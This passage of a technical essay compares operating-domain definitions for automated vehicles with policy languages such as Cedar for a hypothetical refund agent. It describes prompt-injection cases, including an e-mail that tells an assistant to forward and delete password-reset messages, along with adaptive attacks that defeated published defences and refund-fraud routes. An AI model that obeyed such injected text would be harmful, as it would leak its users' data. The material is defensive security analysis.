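| Urban road, rain | – | 50 km/h | 130 km/h |

Only the first row is unchanged by the merger. The merged lists allow 130 km/h on a wet highway, where neither original domain allowed the car to drive at any speed, and 130 km/h through a town. ASAM avoids this by attaching conditions to values. Its combined domain has entries such as `speed @ Urban Roads` and `Rainy @ Urban Roads`, which tie each limit to its original road type.

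The word "combine" can itself be misread. Another of ASAM's examples combines three definitions, which respectively exclude storms, anything heavier than light rain, and snow, into one weather definition. One draft notation joins them with AND, so that all three limits apply. A comment in the other notation suggests a "union" as an alternative. Read literally, a union of the three domains would include a storm without snow, because the third definition excludes only snow. The comment presumably refers to a union of the restrictions, which is an intersection of the domains.

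A tree of attributes has no natural place for a rule that links an attribute under scenery to one under weather. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that ODDs are complex enough to need more general concepts than trees, and describes ontologies as an increasingly popular choice. If there are only a few such rules, a short list of exceptions beside the tree also works.

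The same merger could cost the retailer money. Suppose it replaces the flat limit of 200 pounds with two limits: 200 pounds for verified customers, who have logged in, and 20 pounds for people who have only written from some e-mail address. If an engineer turns this into a list of customers (verified, unverified) and a maximum amount (200), anyone who copies an order number from a discarded parcel can ask for 200 pounds. Each refund $r$ has to satisfy one complete rule:

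$$(\text{verified} \wedge r \le 200) \vee (\text{unverified} \wedge r \le 20).$$

The enforcement point needs both facts at once to check this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. The refund agent's own password for the payment service works for both kinds of customer. The gateway therefore has to get the customer's status from the login system rather than from the model, which may have taken it from a ticket that began "I'm already verified".

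### Forty entries and a million combinations

Ten attributes with four values each need only 40 list entries, but they span $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years. The same growth occurs in *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software, where $N$ categories with only two values each give up to $2^N$ scenarios.

Operating conditions are only part of what a developer has to check. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list four groups of factors that matter for validating an automated vehicle: the ODD, the detection of and response to objects and events, the vehicle's manoeuvres, and fault management. They don't estimate how many combinations these factors produce, and they expect their list to be incomplete. They say developers should either ensure that the vehicle handles each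 combination or declare it outside the intended domain.

They warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely things often happen to some vehicle. The refund agent has the same problem at 1,000 tickets a day, since a combination that occurs once in 10,000 tickets will turn up about every ten days. They also warn that some combinations produce dangerous results even after engineers have dealt with each factor individually. A narrower ODD greatly reduces the number of combinations. If the developer with ten attributes allows only two of the four values for each, the number falls from over a million to 1,024.

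Pairwise testing is a partial answer. The tester picks a small set of combinations in which every pair of values from different attributes occurs at least once. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 such pairs, and every test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. *Combinatorial testing*, from the American standards institute NIST, supports this approach with evidence that most software failures involved one or two interacting factors and none involved more than six. But NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough, because many failures appear only when more than two conditions are true. It advises covering all combinations of four to six factors, which it calls "effectively exhaustive". Covering all combinations of six of the ten attributes takes at least 4,096 tests.

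The method works on driving software. *ComOpT* lets the tester set how many factors to combine and exclude impossible combinations. On Apollo, an open-source driving system, it found situations in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or failed to make simple right turns. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes other work that tested lane changes using three-way combinations.

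The guarantee is weaker for an agent. A language model can handle a combination correctly on one run and get it wrong on the next, so one test per combination proves little. The tests also cover only combinations of attributes that somebody has named, and a dishonest customer has good reason to look for others.

### The lethal trifecta

Pairwise testing can miss the best-known dangerous combination for AI agents. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave that name to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Three yes-or-no properties allow eight possible agents. Pairwise testing can cover every pair of values with just four of them, one with none of the properties and three with two each, so it may never test an agent with all three.

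The combination lets a prompt injection steal data. In Willison's example, an e-mail asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. The theft fails if the assistant can't read the inbox, never reads mail from strangers, or can't send anything.

Checking tools one at a time doesn't help if a single tool has all three properties. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that could leak that code. Vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers. These routes are also hard to list, since an image the agent loads or a link it gives the user to click can carry stolen data.

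A filter that blocks hostile text would make the combination rule unnecessary, but Willison distrusts filters because catching 95 percent of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a supporting study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but most failed more than 90 percent of the time in this study. Removing one of the properties, by contrast, doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

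### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison says. The refund agent could lose thousands of pounds without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses broader properties. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs [A], having access to sensitive systems or private data [B], and changing state or communicating externally [C]. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

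The table shows what happens to the refund agent when the retailer removes each property.

| Property removed | What the refund agent loses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | Tickets written by customers | Nothing left to do |
| [B] Sensitive systems and private data | Order records and the payment service | General advice only |
| [C] Changing state or communicating | Refunds and e-mail without approval | Drafts for staff to approve |

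Only the last version is useful, but it causes the same approval fatigue that users of coding agents experience. According to Meta, a compliant design can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning.

Meta's examples also include a looser limit, under which an e-mail assistant may send messages without approval if they go only to trusted recipients. The retailer could likewise send e-mail only to the address on the order and refunds only to the card that paid for it. This would stop a stranger from receiving another customer's details, but it wouldn't stop a customer from persuading the agent to refund a lamp that arrived intact, because that refund would go to a permitted card.

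Willison liked the rule but objected to its diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that processes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

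The reply answers the objection only for the agent's user. Meta's example of an agent without [B] is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary websites, which matter to the people who run them. The Rule of Two also doesn't protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. An agent might, for example, misread a customer's request in Polish and issue a refund.

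Because the rule applies "within a session", it covers the agent's earlier actions as well as its current one. An agent that reads a hostile ticket at 10.00 and a private record at 10.05 does so in separate calls, but the ticket's text is still in the model's context when the record arrives. A gateway that checks only the current call would miss this. As a remedy, Meta describes a one-way switch in which the agent starts with internet access and loses the ability to communicate once it turns to internal systems. Because [C] also includes changing state, the agent should lose its write access at the same point.

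### Ten refunds of 20 pounds

Vehicle standards describe the conditions of the moment. PAS 1883 does look back a little, since it recommends wind speed as an average over two to ten minutes and gusts as a three-second average, but only to get a steady reading of current weather. A vehicle seldom needs a longer memory, because the past usually leaves a physical trace. An hour of rain leaves a wet road, which is an attribute in its own right. (The rule against motorways in rain ignores this trace, so the car may return to the motorway the minute a downpour stops.)

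A refund leaves no such trace in the next ticket. Suppose an unverified customer writes ten times and gets 20 pounds each time. Every refund satisfies $r_i \le 20$, and the customer has received 200 pounds, the amount the retailer meant to reserve for verified customers. No limit on a single refund can prevent this, however low it is. The retailer needs a limit on the sum,

$$\sum_{i \in W} r_i \le B,$$

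where $W$ is the set of refunds in some period, including the one now proposed, and $B$ is the budget for that period. Starting a new session doesn't help either. It clears the hostile text from the model's view but doesn't bring back the money.

A counter limits how often something happens, for example two refunds per customer in 30 days, so it catches repetition even when the amounts are tiny. A budget limits the total. If the retailer capped the agent's refunds at 2,000 pounds a day, a fault that wrongly paid 40 pounds each time would stop after 50 payments that day. Temporal rules set the sequence of actions or the delay between them. The agent might have to look up a purchase before refunding it, or wait 24 hours after a change of e-mail address before sending anything to the new one. Counters and budgets cannot replace these rules, because a fraud may need only one refund made out of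 sequence.

Limits that depend on past actions fit the vehicle template if the relevant history is expressed as a current attribute. For example, the amount refunded to a customer in the last 30 days is a number that a conditional rule can refer to, just as it can refer to rainfall. Software outside the model has to track this number, because the model may not see earlier tickets and the customer can lie about them.

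Whether the limit works depends on whom the budget covers and when it resets. A budget per customer does little against someone with ten accounts, so the retailer might also count by payment card and delivery address. A budget that resets at midnight lets a customer collect twice in ten minutes, at 23.55 and 00.05, but a rolling 24-hour window prevents this. One fraudster can use up a budget for the whole agent by noon and leave honest customers waiting, so tickets that exceed it should go to staff instead of failing.

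Copies of the agent that run side by side cause another problem. Suppose a customer has 20 pounds left in the budget and sends two tickets at once. Two copies each check the total, find 20 pounds available, and pay it out. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step before the payment goes out, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

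## Machine-readable domain definitions and permission policy languages

Limits such as "no motorways in rain" or a 30-day refund budget are easy to write in English, but an enforcement point needs them in a form a program can evaluate. Vehicle engineers have developed machine-readable ODDs for this purpose, and software engineers write and check permissions in formal languages called policy languages.

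ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD treats a definition as a function. If a taxonomy has $n$ attributes and $V_i$ is the set of values that attribute $i$ can take, the definition is

$$f: V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_n \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\},$$

and the domain is the set of situations for which $f$ is true. ASAM compares this to a query in SQL, the standard database language. Imagine a table with a column for every attribute and a row for every possible situation. The definition is the query's WHERE condition, and the rows it selects make up the domain. Nobody could store such a table, because rainfall alone has infinitely many values, but a program only has to evaluate the condition for the rows it is given.

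*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) credits these semantics to *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021). *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the same idea to monitoring. Current conditions are inside the domain exactly when the specification is true for the vehicle's sensor readings. Even a perfect definition therefore gives the wrong answer if a sensor measures rainfall incorrectly, and the paper notes that measurement methods remain largely unstandardised.

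Under these semantics, two definitions are equivalent if they return the same result for every row, even if their wording differs. The function also stores nothing between evaluations. ASAM calls the specification "stateless" because it doesn't include time, so another program has to supply any running total, such as the last 30 days' refunds, as a column.

### From two draft notations to OpenODD 1.0.0

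The concept paper is a 2021 proposal, but people still confuse it with the standard that ASAM released in April 2025. Seven months after that release, Felske and colleagues cited the 2021 text as "the standard" and wrote that it requires manufacturers to supply an ODD and holds operators responsible for staying inside it. The concept paper mentions both duties, but it attributes them to regulators in many places.

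ASAM's datasheet for version 1.0.0 describes a data model in UML, a standard notation for diagramming data structures. The model doesn't depend on any file format, and mappings show how to write its content in YAML (a plain-text format structured by indentation), in tables such as spreadsheets, or in the scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL. A regulator can therefore read a domain as a spreadsheet while a simulator loads it as YAML.

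| | Concept paper, 2021 | Version 1.0.0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Two drafts, one based on OpenSCENARIO 2 and one with keywords such as `SUITABLE` | YAML, tables and OpenSCENARIO DSL |
| Vocabulary | An external ontology | Taxonomies, structured by the data model |
| Rules | Statements that allow or exclude, plus a global mode | Modular rules for inclusion and exclusion |
| Domains covered | Mainly the ODD | ODD, operational domain, COD and TOD |
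| Metrics, probabilities and queries | Optional extensions | Not among the key components ASAM lists |

The first draft notation survives in the OpenSCENARIO mapping. The datasheet lists no mapping to the second, which looked most like a database query.

A third-party editor shows one way to write definitions with the model. Its makers say in *OpenODD DSL Documentation* that it follows the ASAM standard. According to *Define an ODD Module*, the user names a module, marks it as active, and adds sections that include or exclude conditions. Each section joins its conditions with AND or OR. The conditions come from an imported taxonomy, with units where needed. One module can contain another.

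The choice between AND and OR matters most in exclusions. Rafie and colleagues give the example of a parking assistant whose unsupported conditions are a bad surface (a puddle or snow) AND a bad location (on the shoulder, or partly in the vehicle's lane). Snow in an ordinary parking bay is therefore still inside the domain. If the two conditions were joined with OR, any snow would put the car outside it.

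### Comparing a city with a vehicle

If $T$ is the formula for a city's target domain and $D$ is the formula for a vehicle's ODD, then $T \wedge \neg D$ describes every situation that may arise in the city but that the vehicle wasn't designed for. The ODD covers the city if no situation satisfies this formula; otherwise, a program can display one that does.

In ASAM's example, fog, snow, cyclists and dense traffic satisfy the formula. ASAM overlooks another candidate, on and off ramps. The city's tree lists them but the vehicle's tree doesn't, and they appear in neither the merged tree nor the written conclusions. On a restrictive reading, the ramps are another gap, and a program that evaluated the formula would have reported them.

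The reverse formula, $D \wedge \neg T$, describes conditions that the vehicle can handle but the city isn't expected to produce. These include lorries, because the vehicle's domain excludes only cyclists. Since neither formula is empty, neither domain contains the other.

The first formula also separates ISO 34503's two statements about which domain is larger. The standard requires the ODD to contain the TOD, so $T \wedge \neg D$ must be empty. It also notes that the TOD is often larger, so in practice $T \wedge \neg D$ is often not empty. A developer can test the requirement and should expect the test to fail at first.

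ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not enter the city in automated mode at all. A check of current conditions would be less strict, letting the car drive on a sunny day with light traffic and no cyclists in sight. The stricter answer seems right for cyclists, who can come round a corner without warning. For snow, an operator could instead keep the cars in the depot when the forecast is bad, which narrows $T$ rather than widening $D$.

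The concept paper also sketches a numerical comparison. For each attribute, it divides the number of values two domains share by the number that appear in either, and a weighted sum of these ratios gives a similarity score. But this compares only lists of values, so it misses conditional rules. For example, if two domains both include motorways and A-roads in dry and wet weather, but the second excludes motorways in rain, they still get a perfect score because their lists are identical.

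### The fog example

Formal notation doesn't guarantee that a definition expresses what its author meant. One example in the concept paper describes a vehicle that drives at 0 to 80 km/h, or 0 to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The first draft notation gets this almost right:

```
keep(max_speed < 80 kph)
keep(weather == heavy_fog => (max_speed <= 40 kph))
```

The arrow means "implies", so the second line has no effect in clear weather. The only error is that the first line excludes exactly 80 km/h.

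The second notation defines `speed_high` as above 40 and up to 80 km/h and `speed_low` as 40 or less. It marks `speed_high` as unsuitable in heavy fog and then adds:

```
SUITABLE speed_safe AND speed_low EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog
```

The example doesn't define `speed_safe`. Even if a reader ignores that name, this line excludes low speeds in heavy fog, so the car can't drive in heavy fog at any speed. In restrictive mode, the definition also excludes high speeds in clear weather, because no statement includes them.

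| Situation | Intended | Second notation, restrictive | Second notation, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 30 km/h | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Clear, 60 km/h | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Heavy fog, 30 km/h | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Heavy fog, 60 km/h | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Other examples in the paper have similar faults. In one, the text and the first notation define "too cold" as below 20 °C, but the second notation uses −20. The intended value is presumably −20, since a 20 °C threshold would rule out driving on mild days. In another, a vehicle can drive in any weather except snow, but the code calculates the percentage of "unsuitable" weather by subtracting the percentage of snow from 100. This gives the percentage of suitable weather, so for a country with snow 5 percent of the time, the code would report unsuitable weather 95 percent of the time.

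These errors are in a draft, and it would be unfair to judge the 2025 standard by them, but they show which errors a machine can catch. A parser would reject `speed_safe` because it is undefined. A program comparing the two definitions of "too cold" would find a temperature on which they disagree, such as 10 °C. But no program can determine which definition is right unless someone also writes down what the engineers intended.

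### From YAML to a constraint solver

Programs called constraint solvers do such comparisons. Given a logical formula, a solver either returns values that make it true or proves that none exist. Z3, a widely used solver, accepts formulas in a format called SMT-LIB. Rafie and colleagues built VeriODD to translate YAML definitions into SMT-LIB, a task engineers had previously done by hand.

VeriODD parses the YAML into a tree, converts the tree into formulas, and can then run two checks using Z3. The consistency check tests whether any situation satisfies the ODD. The situation check tests whether the current conditions do. In the parking example, the assistant needs a curved lot longer than 12 metres. The current lot is curved and 13 metres long, but the surface is snow-covered and the car is on the shoulder. Z3 finds the combination unsatisfiable, so the car is outside its domain. With only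 the supported conditions switched on, the same situation passes, which helps an engineer locate the cause.

Rafie and colleagues ran 145 unit tests, which show that the translator produces the expected text but not that an ODD describes what a car can do. They also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, as expected when each situation gets a fresh copy of the solver. The tool also worked on a car manufacturer's own definitions, but confidentiality agreements prevent anyone else from checking those.

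The consistency check is weak because the faulty fog definition would pass once somebody defined the missing name. Driving at 30 km/h in clear weather satisfies the definition. To find the fault, an engineer would have to ask a more specific question, such as whether the car may drive at 30 km/h in heavy fog.

The situation check has a more dangerous weakness when a value is missing. If the road surface sensor fails and provides no reading, the solver can assign any value to the surface, including dry, and report that the situation fits. To be safe, the program should instead check whether the known facts are compatible with being *outside* the domain, and accept the situation only if they aren't. When every value is known, the two checks give the same answer, and ordinary code could evaluate the condition without a solver.

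The printed example also drops the units, so a 13-foot lot and a 13-metre lot would both pass. OpenODD's data model can store units, and Rafie and colleagues list full alignment with OpenODD's latest YAML format as future work.

### Cedar and Rego

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. A program submits each request to Cedar as a principal (who is asking), an action (what they want to do), a resource (what they want to do it to) and a context (any other facts). Here is a policy for the imaginary retailer's refund agent, followed by a prohibition. Amounts are in pence because Cedar has no ordinary floating-point numbers.

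```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"createRefund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.paidBy == "card" &&
  context.amountPence <= 20000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"createRefund",
  resource
)
when { resource.underInvestigation };
```

Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 150 pounds on order 12346. The engine first compares the principal, action and resource with the heading of each policy, and both policies apply. It then evaluates the conditions. The order was paid for by card and 15,000 is no more than 20,000, so the permit holds. If the retailer is investigating the order, the forbid holds too. The engine combines the results by a fixed rule:

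$$\text{allow} \iff (\text{some permit holds}) \wedge \neg(\text{some forbid holds}).$$

A request that no policy mentions is therefore denied, and a single prohibition outweighs any number of permissions.

Missing data also causes trouble here. If an old order record lacks the `underInvestigation` field, the forbid policy produces an error, and Cedar skips policies that produce errors. The permit policy still applies, so the refund goes through. Cedar's validator compares policies with a declared list of fields and flags any policy that uses an optional field without first checking that it exists, but the policy writer still has to decide what a missing value means. The cautious version forbids the refund unless the record explicitly shows that nobody is investigating.

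*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language kept small so that a solver can analyse every policy. The language has no loops, for example. An administrator who edits a policy can check whether the new version allows any request that the old one denied. This check uses the same formula as the city and vehicle example, with the new policy as $T$ and the old one as $D$. If an older version of the retailer's policy had used `<` where the new one has `<=`, the solver would return a refund of exactly 200 pounds as the difference. Ordinary tests would catch this only if somebody thought to try exactly 200 pounds.

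Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, is more general than Cedar. Many companies use Open Policy Agent to control their cloud systems. A Rego rule can search through lists, perform calculations and return any structured result, not only allow or deny. For example, it can add up a list of earlier refunds, whereas Cedar needs another program to supply the total. But Rego policy writers have to program default denial and the priority of prohibitions themselves, and the language's generality makes it harder to analyse automatically. Cedar's restrictions seem worth accepting for a small set of payment rules, though a retailer whose rules depend on long order histories might reasonably prefer Rego.

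### The refund rule as a domain

The next example is the same refund rule written as a domain, in the YAML style that Rafie and colleagues use. The agent's ODD would normally leave out the 200-pound limit because it is a permission, but the example includes it so that readers can compare the two versions.

```
refund_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    paid_by: card
    refund_amount: <= 200 GBP
    ticket_language: english
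    orders_in_ticket: = 1

payment_problems:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    payment_service:
      - slow
      - unavailable

refund_domain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - refund_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - payment_problems
```

The 200 in the YAML domain definition is the largest refund, in pounds, that the developers designed and tested the agent to handle, while the 200 in the Cedar policy is the largest that the retailer has authorised. If the developers later test the agent successfully on refunds of up to 500 pounds, they should change the YAML but not the Cedar policy.

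The domain describes conditions that can be checked even when the agent is idle. If the payment service fails at 3 a.m., anyone monitoring the domain can see that refunds are outside it before the first ticket arrives. The Cedar policy is evaluated only when a request arrives, but it takes into account who is making the request, which the domain leaves out. If the retailer has a second agent that is meant only to answer questions about deliveries, the domain alone gives no reason to stop that agent from issuing a refund.

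Continuous checking matters less for AI agents than for cars. A car keeps moving whether or not its software requests anything, so its operating domain needs continuous monitoring. An agent that makes no calls changes nothing in the outside world, so domain checks at every call catch most of the important problems. These checks can miss changes during a long call, such as a bulk job that pays 500 customers over an hour. They can also miss problems that span several calls. For example, an agent e-mails a customer at 10.02 to promise a refund, which its e-mail policy allows, and then finds that the payment service has been down since 10.01. A monitor that watched the domain could have stopped the e-mail.

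Neither version is complete. ASAM leaves runtime decisions to each vehicle's developers, so the YAML has no effect until someone builds a monitor for it. Cedar is designed to be enforced, but it can use only the facts the calling program supplies, and someone can write a permit without showing that the agent handles refunds well. Both need an outside counter to catch repeated small refunds.

A map format for automated driving combines the two approaches. The NDS Association, which develops standards for navigation data, describes a server that continuously evaluates the attributes of an ODD and marks each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED. The vehicle receives only these labels and uses them to decide whether its automated functions may switch on. Similarly, the retailer could have a monitor evaluate the YAML domain and add the result to the context of every request, and the Cedar permit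 would require that result to be true. The result would need an expiry time, because otherwise a clearance issued before the payment service failed could still allow requests after the failure.

### Policies for agents' tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) is one of several policy systems built specifically for software agents. It lets developers write rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. When a call fails the check, a fallback determines whether the agent stops, asks the user, or receives a message and tries something else. The rules can also change during a task, which partly makes up for the fact that a policy applied to one request at a time has no memory of earlier ones. For example, a rule could lower the agent's refund limit after the agent reads a ticket from an unverified customer.

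Shi, He and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile text tries to divert agents that handle tasks such as e-mail and banking. In the first version of the paper, the share of successful attacks fell from 41.2 to 2.2 percent, and later versions report zero. These results probably overstate what the retailer would gain. An attack in AgentDojo typically needs an action that the user's task doesn't, such as a payment to a stranger's account, so a rule can block the attack without blocking the task. But a customer who lies about a broken lamp requests an ordinary refund, and no rule about the call's arguments can distinguish that request from an honest one.

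*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule as a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. For the refund agent, the trigger could be a proposed refund, the condition an amount above 200 pounds, and the response a request for human inspection. Other responses stop the agent, make it reconsider, or substitute a different action. Substitution would suit a vehicle, because a car that is refused permission to continue still has to slow down.

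AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that restrict what agents can do, was tested on driving software, agents that run code, and agents that control household robots. Hand-written rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe code executions and every hazardous robot action, and the vehicles complied with all the traffic laws tested. Rules generated by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, were less reliable. In the robot tests, about 96 percent of the actions these rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29 percent of the dangerous actions. In the driving tests, they kept the vehicles within the law in only five of eight scenarios. A newer model would probably do better, but someone would still have to measure what its rules miss.

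Both systems leave the developer to write rules that suit many different tasks. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) instead proposes Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it. An agent asked to summarise the morning's e-mail could read messages but not delete them, while one asked to clear out old newsletters could delete those. The model that writes the policy may use only trusted context, such as the user's request, to prevent attackers from influencing the policy. The evidence comes from a small prototype with file and e-mail tools, which shows that the design can work but gives little indication of how well.

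Conseca fits the refund agent poorly. Unlike an assistant, which gets its task from its owner, the refund agent gets its task from the customer's ticket, which a policy writer shouldn't trust. Without the ticket, the model would have only the order record and the retailer's standing instructions, and a fixed Cedar policy can already use those.

AWS's AgentCore is the commercial counterpart. Besides enforcing Cedar policies at its gateway, it can log what it would have blocked without blocking it, so the retailer can try a policy on live tickets first. It can also turn an English description into Cedar and use automated analysis to flag policies that allow everything or can never apply. That analysis would catch a policy that permits nothing, but it would miss a plausible mistake, such as 2,000 pounds instead of 200, because the policy would still allow some actions and block others. AWS's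 introduction to these policies has no attack figures to compare with Progent's. Progent's results don't automatically apply to AgentCore, because they depend as much on the rules Progent's researchers wrote for the benchmark's tools as on the engine that enforced them.

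## Attributes that can be measured while the system runs

Domain definitions and permission policies both compare values, so the system needs a source for those values while it runs. For example, a vehicle allowed to drive in rain of up to 10 mm/h needs a measurement of the current rainfall around it. Khastgir's PAS 1883 defines such measurements carefully, so that two engineers measuring the same weather should get the same result.

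### Wind, rain and light in numbers

Wind needs two numbers, both in metres per second: an average, preferably over two to ten minutes, and the gust, which is the peak of a three-second rolling mean. If $v(s)$ is the wind speed at second $s$, the gust is

$$g = \max_t \frac{1}{3}\int_{t-3}^{t} v(s)\,ds.$$

Suppose the wind blows at 12 m/s for ten minutes, except for one second at 24 m/s. The ten-minute average stays close to 12 m/s, but the highest three-second average is (12 + 12 + 24)/3 = 16 m/s. If the limit is 15 m/s, the vehicle is inside its domain by the ten-minute average but outside it by the three-second average.

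Khastgir requires rainfall to be given as a rate in mm/h, with the time interval and area it covers. If rain falls at 60 mm/h for one minute in an otherwise dry hour, the standard's scale classes it as "violent rain" when measured over that minute but as light rain, at 1 mm/h, when measured over the hour. The area matters because weather radar averages rainfall over a patch of ground, and Khastgir warns that the rain at the vehicle's exact position may be much heavier.

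The standard sets thresholds for light in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. Day is more than 2,000 lux, night is less than 1 lux, and anything between is low ambient light. For fog, the standard suggests the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air weakens a lamp's beam to 5 percent of its original strength. Light fades exponentially in uniform fog, so the range is $\ln(20)/\sigma$, or about $3/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the rate of fading per metre. An instrument can therefore measure the fading over a short path and calculate a range of several hundred metres. Khastgir notes that the figure is directly useful only for sensors that work with visible light, so it is more relevant to cameras than to radar.

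### Snow, "small depths" and a two-millimetre bend

Falling snow is graded by how far a person can see: more than 1 km for light snow, 0.5 to 1 km for moderate snow, and less than 0.5 km for heavy snow. The grades apply only when snow alone is clearly limiting visibility. Khastgir admits that this guidance is qualitative, because snowfall rates are hard to measure and the problem may be how fast snow builds up on surfaces. But a driverless vehicle has nobody aboard to judge visibility, and when snow and mist occur together, it is hard to work out from camera images how much each reduces it.

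The definition used in the Olympic Park trial, part of the Capri project, lacks measurement rules. Its limit of "small depths" for snow and standing water appears only in the checklist, with no figure for a monitor to compare with a reading. The wind limit of 15 m/s could refer to the average speed or to gusts. The rain limit of 10 mm/h has no measurement interval or area, although the standard requires both. In the one-minute shower, the Capri vehicle would be far outside its domain if rainfall were averaged over a minute, but well inside it if averaged over an hour.

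The annex's other example allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a radius of less than 2 millimetres. Khastgir almost certainly meant a curvature below 1/500 per metre. Curvature is the reciprocal of the radius, $\kappa = 1/R$, so that limit would allow radii above 500 metres, which are gentle bends on a fast road. A human reader will easily correct the slip, but a program applying the limit as written would reject every real bend.

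ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD requires units for everything except pure ratios. That rule wouldn't catch this mistake, because metres are a valid unit for a radius. But the paper's second draft notation lets writers declare a plausible range for each quantity, and a range starting at, say, 5 metres would expose the error as soon as someone loaded the file.

### A yes or no for every situation

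OpenODD's concept paper requires a binary boundary, so the language must classify "uncertain" or "fuzzy" situations as either inside or outside. Qualifiers for uncertainty are optional. The verbal scales in PAS 1883 don't fully meet this requirement because some categories overlap. Rain of exactly 7.6 mm/h is both moderate and heavy, and a sky that is one-eighth cloud is both clear and partly cloudy.

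ASAM separates the label from the quantity. "Heavy rain" is an attribute that is true or false, the rainfall rate is a parameter with a unit, and a rule connects them. One example in the paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Without such a rule, people can use the same word for different conditions. ASAM contrasts the label "storm" with a wind speed above 100 km/h, but on the scale in PAS 1883 a storm begins at 24.5 m/s, or about 88 km/h. A 90 km/h wind is therefore a storm by the PAS 1883 figure but not by ASAM's.

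A vehicle needs a yes or no on whether it is inside its domain, because it either keeps driving itself or it doesn't, but the measurement behind that answer is uncertain. If a rain gauge is accurate to within 1 mm/h and the limit is 10 mm/h, a reading of 9.6 could mean the true rate is on either side of the limit, and a conservative monitor would treat any reading above 9 as outside. Rain that hovers around the limit would also make the answer flip every few seconds. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds, so that the vehicle might leave its domain above 9 mm/h and return only below 7. The definition remains binary, and between the two thresholds the monitor keeps its previous answer.

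### Monitoring without a monitoring standard

Khastgir requires the driving system to monitor itself and its ODD attributes while it drives, and the contents list of ISO (2023) includes a clause headed "Monitoring ODD attributes". But both standards leave the detailed requirements out of scope, so a developer who must monitor rainfall has no required accuracy or maximum delay to meet. During trials, a human safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring instead.

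The gap is serious because the safety argument depends on detection. Under *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the vehicle is safe within its conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. ASAM's paper at least suggests how to score the detection. Engineers would record over many drives whether the vehicle was inside its conditions and what the monitor reported, count the errors in both directions, and time how long the monitor takes to detect an exit. The paper's terms can mislead, because its "false positive" means that the monitor reports "inside" when the vehicle is outside, which would be a miss in most other fields.

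Researchers have recently tried to expand what a vehicle can monitor. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models that take images and answer in text can act as ODD sensors without special training. They extended part of ISO's taxonomy to 232 concepts, including road markings, signs and weather, and collected ten images of each. The best-performing method used five prompts, one for each group of concepts, with definitions and step-by-step reasoning.

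This would save developers from training a separate detector for every leaf of the tree. But the classification test measures only recall, the share of images for which a model names the labelled concept. A model that reported rain in every image would score perfectly on rain, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The images mostly show daytime scenes. The researchers also chose each image because it shows its concept unambiguously, but a monitor has to decide ambiguous cases too.

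Ryan and McDermid object that a learned component can fail inside its stated domain, and perfect readings of every attribute would not rule that out. Some of the monitors described in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore check whether incoming data resemble the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign is inside the ODD, so a monitor of road and weather attributes raises no alarm, but the model may not have learned to recognize it.

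*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works in the opposite direction, deriving a readable ODD specification from the conditions in which an object detector performed reliably. Its monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "dim light" can be partly true. This describes gradual deterioration better than a single threshold does, but someone still has to choose the cutoff at which the vehicle stops relying on the detector.

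### What a monitor can know about a refund

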